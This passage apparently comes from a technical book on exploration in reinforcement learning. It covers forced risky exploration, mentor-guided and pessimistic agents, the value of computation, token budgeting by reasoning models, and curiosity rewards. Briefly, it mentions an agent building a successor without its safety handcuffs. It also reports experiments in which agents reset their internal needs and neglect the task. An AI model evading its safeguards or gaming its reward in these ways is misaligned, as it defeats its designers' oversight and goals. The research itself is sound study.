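4. In the second world, the maximum reward is always one trip away. By the No Heaven assumption, what the machine actually earns stays below that by a fixed margin again and again. The machine is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second world, which contradicts the guarantee.
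5. The machine must therefore enter the tunnel infinitely often. Its chance of surviving 100 trips is 37%, its chance of surviving 1,000 is about one in 23,000, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

The machine can escape this only if the opportunity disappears, for example because the tunnel is sealed and no other way to be destroyed remains. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world could lose every means of destroying itself only by losing much of its other power to act. They don't apply the word to a chess program, which never had such means.

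Nearly the same is true of a weakly optimal agent. Either the event happens or the opportunities for it stop making up a lasting share of the agent's time. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this way, even in worlds where the No Heaven assumption is false.

One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing a huge benefit every day, but he thought it unlikely and never tried, whereas an agent with the guarantee would have to jump.

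### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't specify when the fatal trip happens, so an agent whose exploration fades quickly might work usefully for a very long time first. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that lack the guarantee, including AIXI, which may decide that the tunnel isn't worth the risk.

This argument depends on how wide the class of environments is. Step 2 requires the class to include a world where the 13th trip leads to endless reward after 12 trips that led to nothing. A designer who knows the tunnel is ordinary can rule out such worlds in advance, and can then ask for good performance in the remaining worlds without forcing the machine inside. But nobody has a complete list of what can and can't happen in the real world, which is why Cohen and colleagues consider every computable environment.

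Reinforcement learning usually assumes instead that the agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption hides the problem, since an algorithm that relies on it may fail catastrophically where it is false. The assumption is still useful, though. Leike and colleagues prove that in environments where the loss from recovering becomes small enough over time, Thompson sampling's average loss per step goes to zero, given a suitable discount function.

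### Leaving risky exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores by letting a mentor choose the action. Otherwise, it maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs. As with Inq, its chance of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn, in this case about both the world and the mentor's habits.

If the effective horizon is bounded, Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and in the limit it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because Mentee may never discover rewards that the mentor doesn't look for. The mentor must avoid disasters but doesn't have to be an expert. If the mentor could recognize every dangerous action, Cohen and colleagues would prefer to let it veto the agent's choices. They developed Mentee because a person may never carry out some complicated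 and dangerous series of actions, yet fail to recognize the danger when an agent starts on it.

They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The other learners explored until they fell into traps. Only Mentee could draw on the mentor's knowledge of the traps, so its lead over the other learners mostly reflects the value of that knowledge. Its lead over the mentor is better evidence that it had learned to find rewards.

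Mentee can still destroy itself while exploiting if its beliefs about some untried action are wrong. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to prevent this by making the agent averse to novelty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent has been getting decent rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose.

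For example, suppose the cube machine gets a reward of 0.2 a day and assigns a new tunnel a 99% chance of giving 1 forever and a 1% chance of giving the worst possible reward forever. If the worst reward is 0, the tunnel is worth 0.99 and the machine goes in. If it is −100, the tunnel is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 and the machine stays out. The dogmatic prior deters an agent in the same way, but here mentors do the exploring that the pessimism suppresses.

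A mentor takes over in two situations. One is when the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, which is a sign that it no longer trusts its own plans. The other is at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for a period that slowly lengthens. The expected number of exploratory mentor steps in the first T steps is at most about:

T^(2/3) × ln T / (4 × (1 − γ))

At γ = 0.9, that is about 35% of the first million steps, 5% of the first billion and 0.7% of the first trillion. The mentor's share tends to zero, but a human mentor would be busy for a long time. In return, the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but a vanishing share of steps.

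The safety guarantee covers events that a short program can recognize. If L is large enough, the agent's own reward-maximizing policy is never the first to cause such an event, so if the mentors never cause it, the agent never will. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the required L. The expected number of emergency takeovers over the agent's whole life is finite, but its bound grows in proportion to L, so protecting against an event that takes 20 more bits to describe multiplies the bound by about a million.

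Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits. Nobody can compute the agent exactly, and they report no experiments. The agent can't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so it may be unable to do anything that requires more skill than its mentors have. It might also build a successor that lacks the handcuffs.

### Choosing how far to explore

A guarantee that holds across many worlds is often worth having when a learner's mistakes are minor and reversible, as when it chooses between web pages. The guarantee protects the learner against a bad prior, and the added exploration loses only some reward. But if the learner can destroy itself or do permanent damage, the same guarantee requires it to keep taking risks that are pointless according to its own evidence.

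An agent that explores only as far as its beliefs justify weighs danger in the same calculation as everything else. At γ = 0.9, the cube machine's mine is worth 100 cubes, so a 1% chance of destruction lowers the expected value of a trip into the tunnel by 1 cube. The machine should go in if it expects to gain more than that plus the value of the digging it misses, and it should stop once failed trips have lowered the expected gain too far. At γ = 0.99, the mine is worth 1,000 cubes, so the same risk lowers the expected value by 10. Patience raises the value of both information and survival, so a more patient agent doesn't always explore more.

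This approach is weak because it depends entirely on the prior. A machine that wrongly thinks the tunnel is safe will go in, and one with a dogmatic prior won't look at a safe patch nearby. Cohen and colleagues suggest a way to reduce that dependence by comparing their problem to raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings close to a world where every mistake is recoverable, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. A designer could likewise let a learner explore thoroughly in a simulation or a fenced-off site, and afterwards let it explore only when its beliefs favor the risk. This works to the extent that the protected world resembles the real one, and the learner would still need a mentor for dangers that appear only outside the fence.

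## Deciding how long to think before acting

An agent can find things out by working through what it already knows, for example by running some simulations in its head. Thinking can't make a tunnel collapse on the agent, but it uses time and energy that the agent could spend on acting.

Thinking would be pointless for an ideal reasoner. The laws of probability require an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it is certain of. An agent that met this requirement and had a complete map of a site would already know the yield of every possible way of digging it. Calculating couldn't change the agent's probabilities, and therefore couldn't change its choice.

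Real agents fall far short of this. The cube machine may have the whole map in memory and still not know which of two digging plans yields more, because it hasn't done the calculation. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, treats the result of thinking as internal information. The machine can value a calculation in the same five steps as a test of site B, using a probability for each answer the calculation might give. By the theorem on free information, the calculation's average value is never negative, ignoring the resources it uses, as long as the machine handles the answer correctly. Every real agent faces some choices that a calculation could change, and for those the value is positive.

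### The value of a computation

Suppose plan A yields 10 cubes for certain. The map determines plan B's yield, but the machine hasn't worked it out. Judging by similar plans, it gives B a 0.25 chance of yielding 14 cubes and a 0.75 chance of yielding 7. B's expected yield is 8.75 cubes, so without further thought the machine should choose A.

If it calculates first, it will choose B when B yields 14 and A otherwise, for an average of 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 10 = 11 cubes. That is 1 cube more than it would average by choosing A without calculating, even though three times out of four the calculation will only confirm the choice of A. If each minute of calculation loses 0.1 cubes of digging, a five-minute calculation has a net gain of 0.5 cubes, and one that takes more than ten minutes isn't worth starting.

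The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made this the basis of a general rule for choosing what to think about. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, give their definition. The value of a computation is the improvement in the decision that the agent can expect if it does the computation and then continues to think as well as possible, minus the cost of all that thinking:

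VOC = E[max over a of EU(a) after thinking] − max over a of EU(a) now − E[cost of thinking]

The agent does the computation with the highest VOC. When none is positive, it stops and takes the act that looks best.

The phrase "continues to think as well as possible" makes the definition hard to use, because the value of one thought depends on the thoughts that may follow it. Sezener gives the example of a chess player who ignores a complicated move because she couldn't work through its consequences before her clock ran out. An easy way around this is to value each computation as if it were the last.

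### Why looking one computation ahead stops too early

Suppose that plan B yields 14 cubes only if it passes two checks, each with probability 0.5, and that each check reduces the total by 0.3 cubes. The chance that B is the better plan is still 0.25.

| Policy | Average yield | Average cost of thinking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A at once | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Do one check, then choose | 10.25 | 0.3 | 9.95 |
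| Do one check, and the other only if B passes the first | 11 | 0.45 | 10.55 |
| Always do both checks | 11 | 0.6 | 10.4 |

An agent that looks one computation ahead compares only the first two rows, so it acts without thinking and misses the best policy, which is in the third row. The first check is worth little by itself, since passing it raises B's expected yield only to 10.5. Most of its value comes from showing whether the second check is worth doing.

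The one-step rule is exact if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before it. Callaway and colleagues describe a case where this condition fails. An emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and failing to evacuate a city that is then hit does great harm. One simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, but two or more could be.

Russell and Wefald called the single-step assumption "untenable in general" in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). Even so, their Othello program soundly beat a standard search program that scored positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

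### Thinking as a decision process

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, put the whole problem into the form of a Markov decision process. Its states are the agent's beliefs, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, but its actions take place inside the agent. At each step the agent either does a computation, at a cost c, or stops and receives the expected utility of the act that then looks best. The best policy maximizes

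E[expected utility of the best act when thinking stops − c × N]

where N is the number of computations it does.

The one-step rule has been proven never to continue thinking for too long, though it may stop too early. Whenever it recommends another computation, the best policy would also do one. If it recommends stopping now and in every state the agent could reach by thinking further, then stopping is correct.

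The best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the example with two checks, this limit is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, and the best policy does 1.5 computations on average.

A limit on how long an agent thinks on average doesn't limit how long it thinks in each case. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one act succeeds half the time. A second act has a success rate that is equally likely to be one third or two thirds, and the agent can simulate this act any number of times. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the second act is better, and each failure halves them. Suppose a real success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts 0.005 from the total. The best policy then stops when successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average but can take any number in a single case.

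After every two simulations, there is a 4/9 chance that successes and failures are level again. The agent's beliefs are then exactly what they were at the start, so if thinking was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile now. About one time in 660, the agent will run at least 18 simulations and spend 0.09 or more on them, although perfect information was worth only 0.083 at the start. A fixed limit on simulations could prevent this but would not be optimal, because what the agent has already spent doesn't affect whether another simulation is worth its cost.

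Some problems have a fixed limit on the number of simulations worth running. If one act succeeds with known probability λ and the agent has a uniform prior over the other act's success rate, the best policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. With λ = 0.6 and c = 0.01, the limit is 21 simulations.

### How thinking differs from a bandit

These are the same two options as in the earlier bandit with a sure reward of 0.6, where the new arm wasn't worth trying with fewer than four pulls left. A thinker that will act only once can still gain from simulating the new arm, because simulating doesn't require giving up the sure reward. One simulation raises the expected reward by 0.033, before subtracting the penalty for running it, because a simulated success raises the new arm's estimate to 0.667.

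A simulation usually takes the same amount of computation whether the simulated act looks good or bad. A program that picks its simulations by a bandit rule therefore simulates unpromising acts too rarely, as a low-regret learner does in an experiment where only the final choice counts. Bandit rules also don't specify when to stop, because they are designed for an endless series of trials.

The Gittins index, which solves many bandit problems, doesn't work here either. Hay and colleagues consider an agent that can examine two uncertain options at a cost of 0.2 each. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and the second 0.25 or 1.75. If there is also a sure option worth 0, the agent should examine the first option first, which gives an expected net value of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with the second. If the sure option is worth 1, the agent should start with the second,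 which gives 1.2, compared with 1.14 for starting with the first. No index could give both answers, because an option's index depends only on that option. The index did work for the search through boxes because the agent had to open a box before it could keep the prize, whereas a thinker may choose an option that it hasn't examined.

Hay and colleagues modified a Go program that used a bandit rule to choose which games to simulate. They replaced that rule with an estimate of the value of information for choosing which immediate move to simulate, and they let the program stop early and save unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the original. The advantage was smaller with far fewer or far more simulations, when there was little to gain from saving them.

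### Who decides how long to decide?

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. If building the table of four policies reduced the cube machine's output by 0.6 cubes, it would lose more than the 0.55 that the best policy gains, and it would have done better to choose A without thinking. It could first compute whether the table is worth building, but then it would have to decide whether that computation is worth doing, and so on without end.

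Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning. Sezener points out that doing it perfectly at one level requires a great deal of computation at the level above, and that this problem tends to grow with each level. An agent that already reasons well may do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, though a limited amount can still be better than either.

In 1971, I. J. Good proposed "type II rationality", or "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian read this as requiring the best deliberation in each separate decision, which no program can achieve because finding the best deliberation also takes time. They propose judging the agent's program instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its hardware could run would do better overall in its environment. Such an agent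 may still think for too long in some cases and not long enough in others.

This moves the work of finding a good rule to the designer, or to a training process, and spreads it over many decisions. Suppose discovering the rule "do one check, and the other only if B passes the first" uses up 100 cubes. Over 1,000 similar sites, that is 0.1 cubes per site, for a gain of 0.55 at each. The regress ends in practice because at some level the agent follows a rule without asking whether it should. Russell and Subramanian prove that designers can build bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines, which they illustrate with an automated mail-sorting facility, but nobody can do the same for a general-purpose agent.

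Agents follow two main kinds of rules. One kind is an approximation that a designer works out by hand, such as looking one step ahead. Hay and colleagues offer a better one, the "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further computations but only about one act at a time. In their tests with 25 options, it clearly outperformed the one-step rule, which stopped as soon as no single simulation could change its choice.

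Other rules are learned through practice. If more thinking never makes decisions worse on average, the benefit of thinking lies between the value of doing one computation and the value of perfect information, both of which are easier to compute. Callaway and colleagues' program learns how much weight to give these two values and the cost of thinking. In one test it had to predict a yes-or-no outcome, winning 1 if it was right and losing 1 if it was wrong, and it could buy up to 29 pieces of evidence first. At every price of evidence, the learned rule scored within about 5% of the best possible policy. It beat the one-step rule by 20% on average at the prices where thinking more than once was worthwhile. Training took 500 rounds of 2,500 decisions each, so a learned rule of this kind is useful only for an agent that will face the same sort of decision many times.

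### Whether reasoning models ration their thinking

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token takes computation, so designers need the models to stop at a suitable point. Training has given them some rule for stopping, and researchers have begun to test whether that rule reflects the value of further thinking.

Models often continue reasoning after they have found the answer, which is one sign that they may not judge well when to stop. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, describe a math problem that a small model solved in 500 tokens before writing another 452. All three small models they examined wrote unnecessary steps in more than half of their answers. Continuing has some value as a check, since a model can't be sure that its first answer is right. But the models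 seem to have better information than they use. When Huang and colleagues had a model follow several lines of reasoning at once and keep those it rated most probable, accuracy on 100 problems rose from 84% to 92%, and the final responses were 24% shorter. Producing these shorter responses didn't save computation, because the model had to pursue several lines. The researchers then trained models to reason this way in a single attempt, which improved both accuracy and efficiency.

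Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested rationing directly in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* by giving seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 math questions. The models saw each question's point value and had one token budget for the whole exam. They could answer in any order and skip questions. The table gives correlations between the tokens a model spent on a question and three features of the question, averaged over the models. The last column covers only the five open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves.

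| Questions in exam | Later position | Greater difficulty | More points | Questions seriously attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 | 80% |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 | 61% |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 | 40% |

The models worked through the questions roughly in the order given and ran short of tokens before the end. Point values had almost no effect. This is the clearest evidence against rationing tokens by value, because a model can see that one question is worth 15 points and another 1 without estimating anything. In one set of ten-question exams, 32% of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with up to 40,960 tokens for each. This is weaker evidence, since a model can't always tell in advance which questions it can't answer.

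When the easiest questions carried the most points, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower with the hardest questions first than with them last. An agent that chose questions by value would have reordered them. Telling the models to plan their budget made them spread tokens over more questions, but not favor the valuable ones. On the 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower, by 5 points on average, than when each question got an equal share of the budget. Part of that gap may come from the distraction of seeing many questions at once. Fan and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

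*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) suggests that people and reasoning models differ in when they give up. It reanalyzes published data from people and six models on the same problems. On 400 visual puzzles, the models tended to write more on the puzzles that took people longer, so both responded to difficulty. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful attempts were about 21% shorter than their failed ones. A test of intuitive reasoning gave a similar pattern. On a third task, successful attempts were longer for both groups when Wang analyzed each group separately, though each model made so few errors there that the result is uncertain.

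Some people apparently give up quickly when they see no way forward, whereas the models keep writing. Continuing may be rational, because if each extra stretch of reasoning has a fair chance of leading to the answer, a good policy will produce many long failures. The models may also lose less by continuing than people do, or training may have rewarded length for its own sake. To separate some of these explanations, Wang proposes randomly assigning different token budgets to the same model and problem and checking whether accuracy keeps rising with the budget.

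Current models can make better use of computation when a surrounding program makes them compare possible next steps before choosing one. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built an agent in which a controller repeatedly reviews the work so far, proposes further computations, judges which is worth running with the remaining budget, and assigns it to worker models. The controller's own calls count against the same budget. The comparison agent used the same workers but chose each step in a single call. With three models on four benchmarks, the agent with the controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons at the largest budgets, by 0.4 to 9.2 points.

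On a task of rebuilding software with Claude Opus 4.8, the controller scored below the simpler agent with 400 model calls (56.6% against 62.7%) but above it with 1,200 (67.2% against 65.3%). This is the overhead of metareasoning that Sezener describes, and here the controller needed a long run to make up for it. On chess problems, the controller did worse than the simpler agent. The researchers' first look at those runs suggests that extra checking sometimes replaced a correct answer, so thinking can make a real agent's results worse even before counting the computation it uses.

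The results don't show that the controller calculates value well. It judges value by following a written prompt, without estimating it numerically. Part of the gain may also come from doing more work. On the software task, the simpler agent with GPT-5.5 stopped after using about 18% of its allowance, while the agent with the controller used most or all of it with every model.

### How far a drive to think follows from other goals

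A goal gives an agent a reason to think whenever the answer could change what it does and the expected improvement is greater than what it gives up by thinking. This reason is stronger for a more patient agent. Suppose the cube machine's two plans are permanent, with A yielding 10 cubes a day and B yielding 14 or 7, and the calculation takes a full day without digging. With a daily discount factor of γ, starting plan A at once is worth 10 / (1 − γ). Thinking first leads to an expected 11 cubes a day starting a day later, which is worth γ × 11 / (1 − γ). Thinking is better only if γ is above 10/11, or about 0.91, so the machine should start digging if γ = 0.9 and think first if γ = 0.99.

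If the machine can calculate while it digs, it loses no digging time, and it can switch to B later if B turns out to be better. An agent with spare computing power therefore has a reason to keep thinking about even a small goal, such as the 32 paperclips in Bostrom's example.

Nearly any goal can motivate an agent to think, but only as long as thinking is worth the time and resources it uses. An agent that could judge this perfectly would think the right amount without valuing thinking for its own sake. Real agents can't, so they rely on built-in or learned rules, which may make them think when their goals give them no reason to. In the exams, a model thought for a long time about the first question mostly because it came first, so this was poor evidence of how much the model cared about the answer.

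## Deciding whether a limited agent needs a curiosity reward

A limited agent can follow a built-in rule for exploring, just as it can for thinking. In reinforcement learning, designers usually do this by adding an intrinsic reward to the extrinsic reward, which is the reward for the task itself, such as the number of cubes made. A mechanism inside the agent generates the intrinsic reward, for instance whenever the agent sees something new. The agent maximizes the sum of the two, so the designer has deliberately given it a goal that differs from the designer's own.

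### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, worked out what it means for such a reward to be a good one. The designer starts with a particular learner, limits included, and a way to score everything that happens in its lifetime. They call the score fitness, because in nature evolution does the designing and the score is reproductive success. The optimal reward function is:

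r* = the r in R that maximizes E[F(h)]

Here R is the set of reward functions the agent could use, and h is the history it produces when it tries to maximize r in an environment drawn at random from those it might face. F(h) is the fitness of that history. R includes the function that rewards the agent for fitness as it is gained, so r* is at least as good as that function on average.

If an agent plans perfectly, its prior matches the real chances of meeting each environment, and its reward is fitness, it follows the policy with the highest expected fitness. No other reward could lead it to a better policy. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) state a similar claim as a conjecture in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*.

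The condition on the prior matters as much as the one on planning. The machine with the dogmatic prior planned perfectly but never left its mine. With γ = 0.9, it valued staying at 100 cubes, so a one-time bonus worth more than 100 cubes for digging the patch would have made it dig there and find 50 cubes a day.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, uses the framework to explain why animals, which are also limited agents, explore. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach one. The urge doesn't fade when exploring stops leading to food, as it should if rats had merely learned to associate the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the motive evolved because exploring helped animals reproduce.

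### What the best rewards turned out to be

The first simulations found good rewards by trying thousands of them. In one small world, an agent gains fitness only by eating, but it can't eat while thirsty. The best of 3,240 reward functions penalized thirst, although drinking didn't directly increase fitness. When the penalty was too large, agents spent so much time drinking that they ate less.

In another world, there are two boxes in random corners of a grid. A closed box holds food, which escapes unless the agent eats it right after opening the box. In one version, the boxes have no food for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave 0.3 or 0.5 for eating and −0.05 for most hungry steps, but only −0.01 for a hungry step on which a box was opening. Agents with this reward opened boxes during the first half and had learned how to by the time food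 appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn about the boxes. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, and those agents ate less.

The foraging world shows why a bonus may need to last. A worm lies at the end of one of three corridors. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see a worm until it reaches it, and its model of the world has no memory of where it has just looked. The best reward combined two parts:

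reward = 0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Sorg and colleagues compared agents over 200,000 steps:

| Agent | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.1 |
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Rewarded for eating and for actions not taken recently | 745 |
| Remembers where it has looked and plans accordingly | 1,153 |

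The agent rewarded only for eating got stuck, because its model kept predicting worms where it had found them before. The agent with the extra reward had the same faulty model but searched the corridors systematically. The extra reward never faded, and if it had, this agent would eventually have got stuck too.

The best evidence that a changed reward is useful because the agent is limited comes from a version in which the agent could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. With zero steps of planning, it moved at random whatever its reward. With eight or more, it could always plan a route to the worm, and no changed reward could do better than the reward for eating. In between, changing the reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two or more additional steps of planning.

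The best extra reward isn't always curiosity. In a third version, the agent's sensor couldn't distinguish two locations inside a dark room, so its predictions there kept failing, and a bonus for prediction error would have drawn it into the room. The best reward included a small, fading bonus for rarely tried actions and a large, lasting penalty for places the agent predicted badly. With this reward, the agent ate 895 worms per 10,000 steps, compared with 138 when rewarded only for eating.

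All these worlds are tiny, and the researchers chose which features a reward could depend on with each agent's weakness in mind. The experiments show that changing the reward can make up for an agent's limit, but a designer who doesn't know the agent's weakness may pick features that don't help.

### Rewards learned by gradient

Trying every reward is feasible only when there are few to try. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced the search with a method that improves the reward in small steps from the agent's own experience, but it worked only for agents that plan. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the idea to agents that learn a policy directly.

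1. The agent acts for one episode.
2. It adjusts its policy to increase the sum of the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards.
3. The method calculates how a small change in the intrinsic reward would have altered that adjustment, and how this would have affected the extrinsic reward.
4. It changes the intrinsic reward in the direction that increases the extrinsic reward alone.

In tests on 15 Atari games and several simulated robots, agents with learned intrinsic rewards did better on most tasks. The published game results are the best from a search over settings of the new method, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

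Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained one reward over many lifetimes, each with a new, untrained agent. In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 episodes. The learned reward drew agents to unvisited places until they found the goal, then drew them straight back to it in later episodes. Standard bonuses for novelty and prediction error kept pulling agents away from the goal even after they had found it.

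In another test, three objects had unknown values that were fixed for each lifetime: A between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward encouraged agents to try A and C and settle on the better one, and discouraged them from visiting B. A value-of-information calculation would lead to the same behavior, because B can never be better than C. The reward also worked for agents with different actions or a different learning algorithm. When nothing changed between training and use, a method that passed on a whole trained policy did better.

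### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

A bonus that a designer picks by hand can make a worse policy the best one for the agent. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus that never does. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward at each step:

bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose the potential is 2 for each patch the cube machine has surveyed, and γ = 0.9. The first survey earns a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. On every later day the machine receives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. The discounted sum of those losses is also 1.8, so they cancel the bonus. A perfect planner would ignore the bonus, but a learner that hasn't yet discovered the later losses may survey the patch because of it.

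The potential here depends on what the agent knows, which is allowed because a Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose states include beliefs, is itself an MDP. Lidayan and colleagues treat all added rewards as shaping in this larger MDP and give broad criteria for when a bonus does limited harm.

A potential-based bonus adds the same total to every policy, which is stricter than necessary to keep the best policy best. If the best policy is worth 100 cubes and the next best is worth 96, a bonus that adds 1 to the first and 3 to the second changes the totals to 101 and 99 but not their order. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) is about these looser corrections, in which the total bonus can depend on the agent's actions. They are difficult to use because a learner has only rough estimates of these totals while it is exploring, which is when it needs the bonus.

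These corrections speed up learning without changing what the agent should finally do, so they can't help an agent whose limits are permanent. Singh and colleagues cite a proof that potential-based bonuses are equivalent to giving the learner different initial estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. The forager with no memory needed a reward that permanently changed its behavior.

### The noise trap

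A noise trap is a source of endless unpredictable, useless signals that attracts agents rewarded for surprise. The standard example is a television showing random static. In an experiment by Yuri Burda and colleagues, a curious agent could change the channel of such a television. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, reports that the television drastically slowed the agent's learning, though the agent sometimes still learned the task. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, one widely used bonus for unfamiliar observations leads agents into needless danger, a habit researchers call "dancing with skulls".

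The surprise of an observation is −log₂ of the probability the agent gave it. Its average splits into two parts:

expected surprise = expected information gain + the unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew the true environment

Only the first part is learning. Suppose the cube machine thinks site B has a 40% chance of being rich, and it can read one of three scanners there. One scanner is always right, one is right 80% of the time, and one is broken and gives random readings.

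| Scanner | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Broken | 1.00 | 0 |

A machine rewarded for surprise prefers the broken scanner and would read it forever, while one rewarded for information gain prefers the perfect scanner and stops after one reading because it has nothing more to learn about the site.

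Orseau studied this difference in knowledge-seeking agents, relatives of AIXI that receive reward only for learning. In a deterministic environment, the second part of the sum is zero, so seeking surprise is the same as seeking information. In a random environment, the two differ. According to Viteri and colleagues, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter observed in 2013 that surprise-seeking agents are drawn to noise. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximizes information gain learns to predict the results of courses of action it doesn't take.

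A curiosity reward that doesn't draw an agent to noise can still reward it for information that is useless for its task. For example, an information-gain reward would still reward the cube machine for running the 55% test of site B, even though that test is worthless.

### Rewards that skip the informative action

Viteri and colleagues found in October 2026 that several common curiosity rewards can fail even when the agent can take the most informative action without penalty. In their example, a machine has an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At startup, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. Play mode never reveals this, but its display keeps showing random digits and colors, generated by a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear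 the alarm in either mode.

Inspecting gives the agent strictly better evidence than playing. By inspecting, the agent loses only the display, and since it knows the display's rule, it could generate equally good output itself. If it plays instead, it can't be sure that the alarm won't ring later, however long it waits.

Policies that maximize these rewards nevertheless choose to play:

- **Novelty.** A bonus for rarely seen observations favors the busy display over the blank one. Every best policy skips the inspection if the agent adds up its bonuses over 64 steps or more.
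- **Surprise.** The first reading is equally unpredictable in both modes, but afterwards only the display keeps producing surprises. The best policies skip the inspection at every discount factor below 1.
- **Empowerment.** This reward measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes. Pressing buttons changes the digits on the display, so the best policies play.

An information-gain reward makes the agent inspect at every discount factor below 1, because inspecting gives the answer immediately. Without discounting, the agent is indifferent between inspecting and waiting. It gains two bits in total either way, since its average uncertainty about the alarm shrinks to zero if it waits forever.

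How much an agent loses by playing depends on whether the loss is judged by its own beliefs or across every possible world. In the example, the prior gives a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, and the probability that it rings at a given moment halves with each extra moment of delay. After ten silent moments, the chance that the alarm will still ring is only about one in 1,000, so by its own beliefs the agent has lost little. Viteri and colleagues use a stricter standard, requiring evidence that is reliable in every possible world, including those where the alarm rings very late. But an agent that had to act on the answer immediately would lose something by either standard.

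They also prove that curiosity rewards do work in one setting. If there are finitely many possible worlds, the prior gives each a positive probability, and the agent adds up its rewards without discounting, then an information-gain reward always gives a higher total to a policy that explores strictly better. The finite number matters because a small average error then rules out a large error in any one world. If every world has a probability of at least 0.01, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.1 in any of them.

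The reward also has to depend on how much the agent ends up knowing, not how it gets there. Suppose an agent can learn either four unknown bits at once or only three of them, one at a time. Information gain totals 4 for the first option and 3 for the second, so it favors the better one. A reward for the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities gives 1.875 for learning four bits at once but 1 for each single bit, or 3 in total, so the agent prefers to learn only three.

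### Satisfying the reward and neglecting the task

Some designers cap the total reward an agent can earn from an internal signal, so that exploiting the signal can't earn it much. Metoyer tested this in November 2026. In one task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three internal needs (to see new views, pick things up and open doors) and earned reward whenever their combined level fell. That level started at 0.75, so no agent could earn more than 0.75 per episode from reducing it.

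In some runs, Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Across four settings, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. On a second task, they succeeded in all 20 runs without it and in none of the 20 with it.

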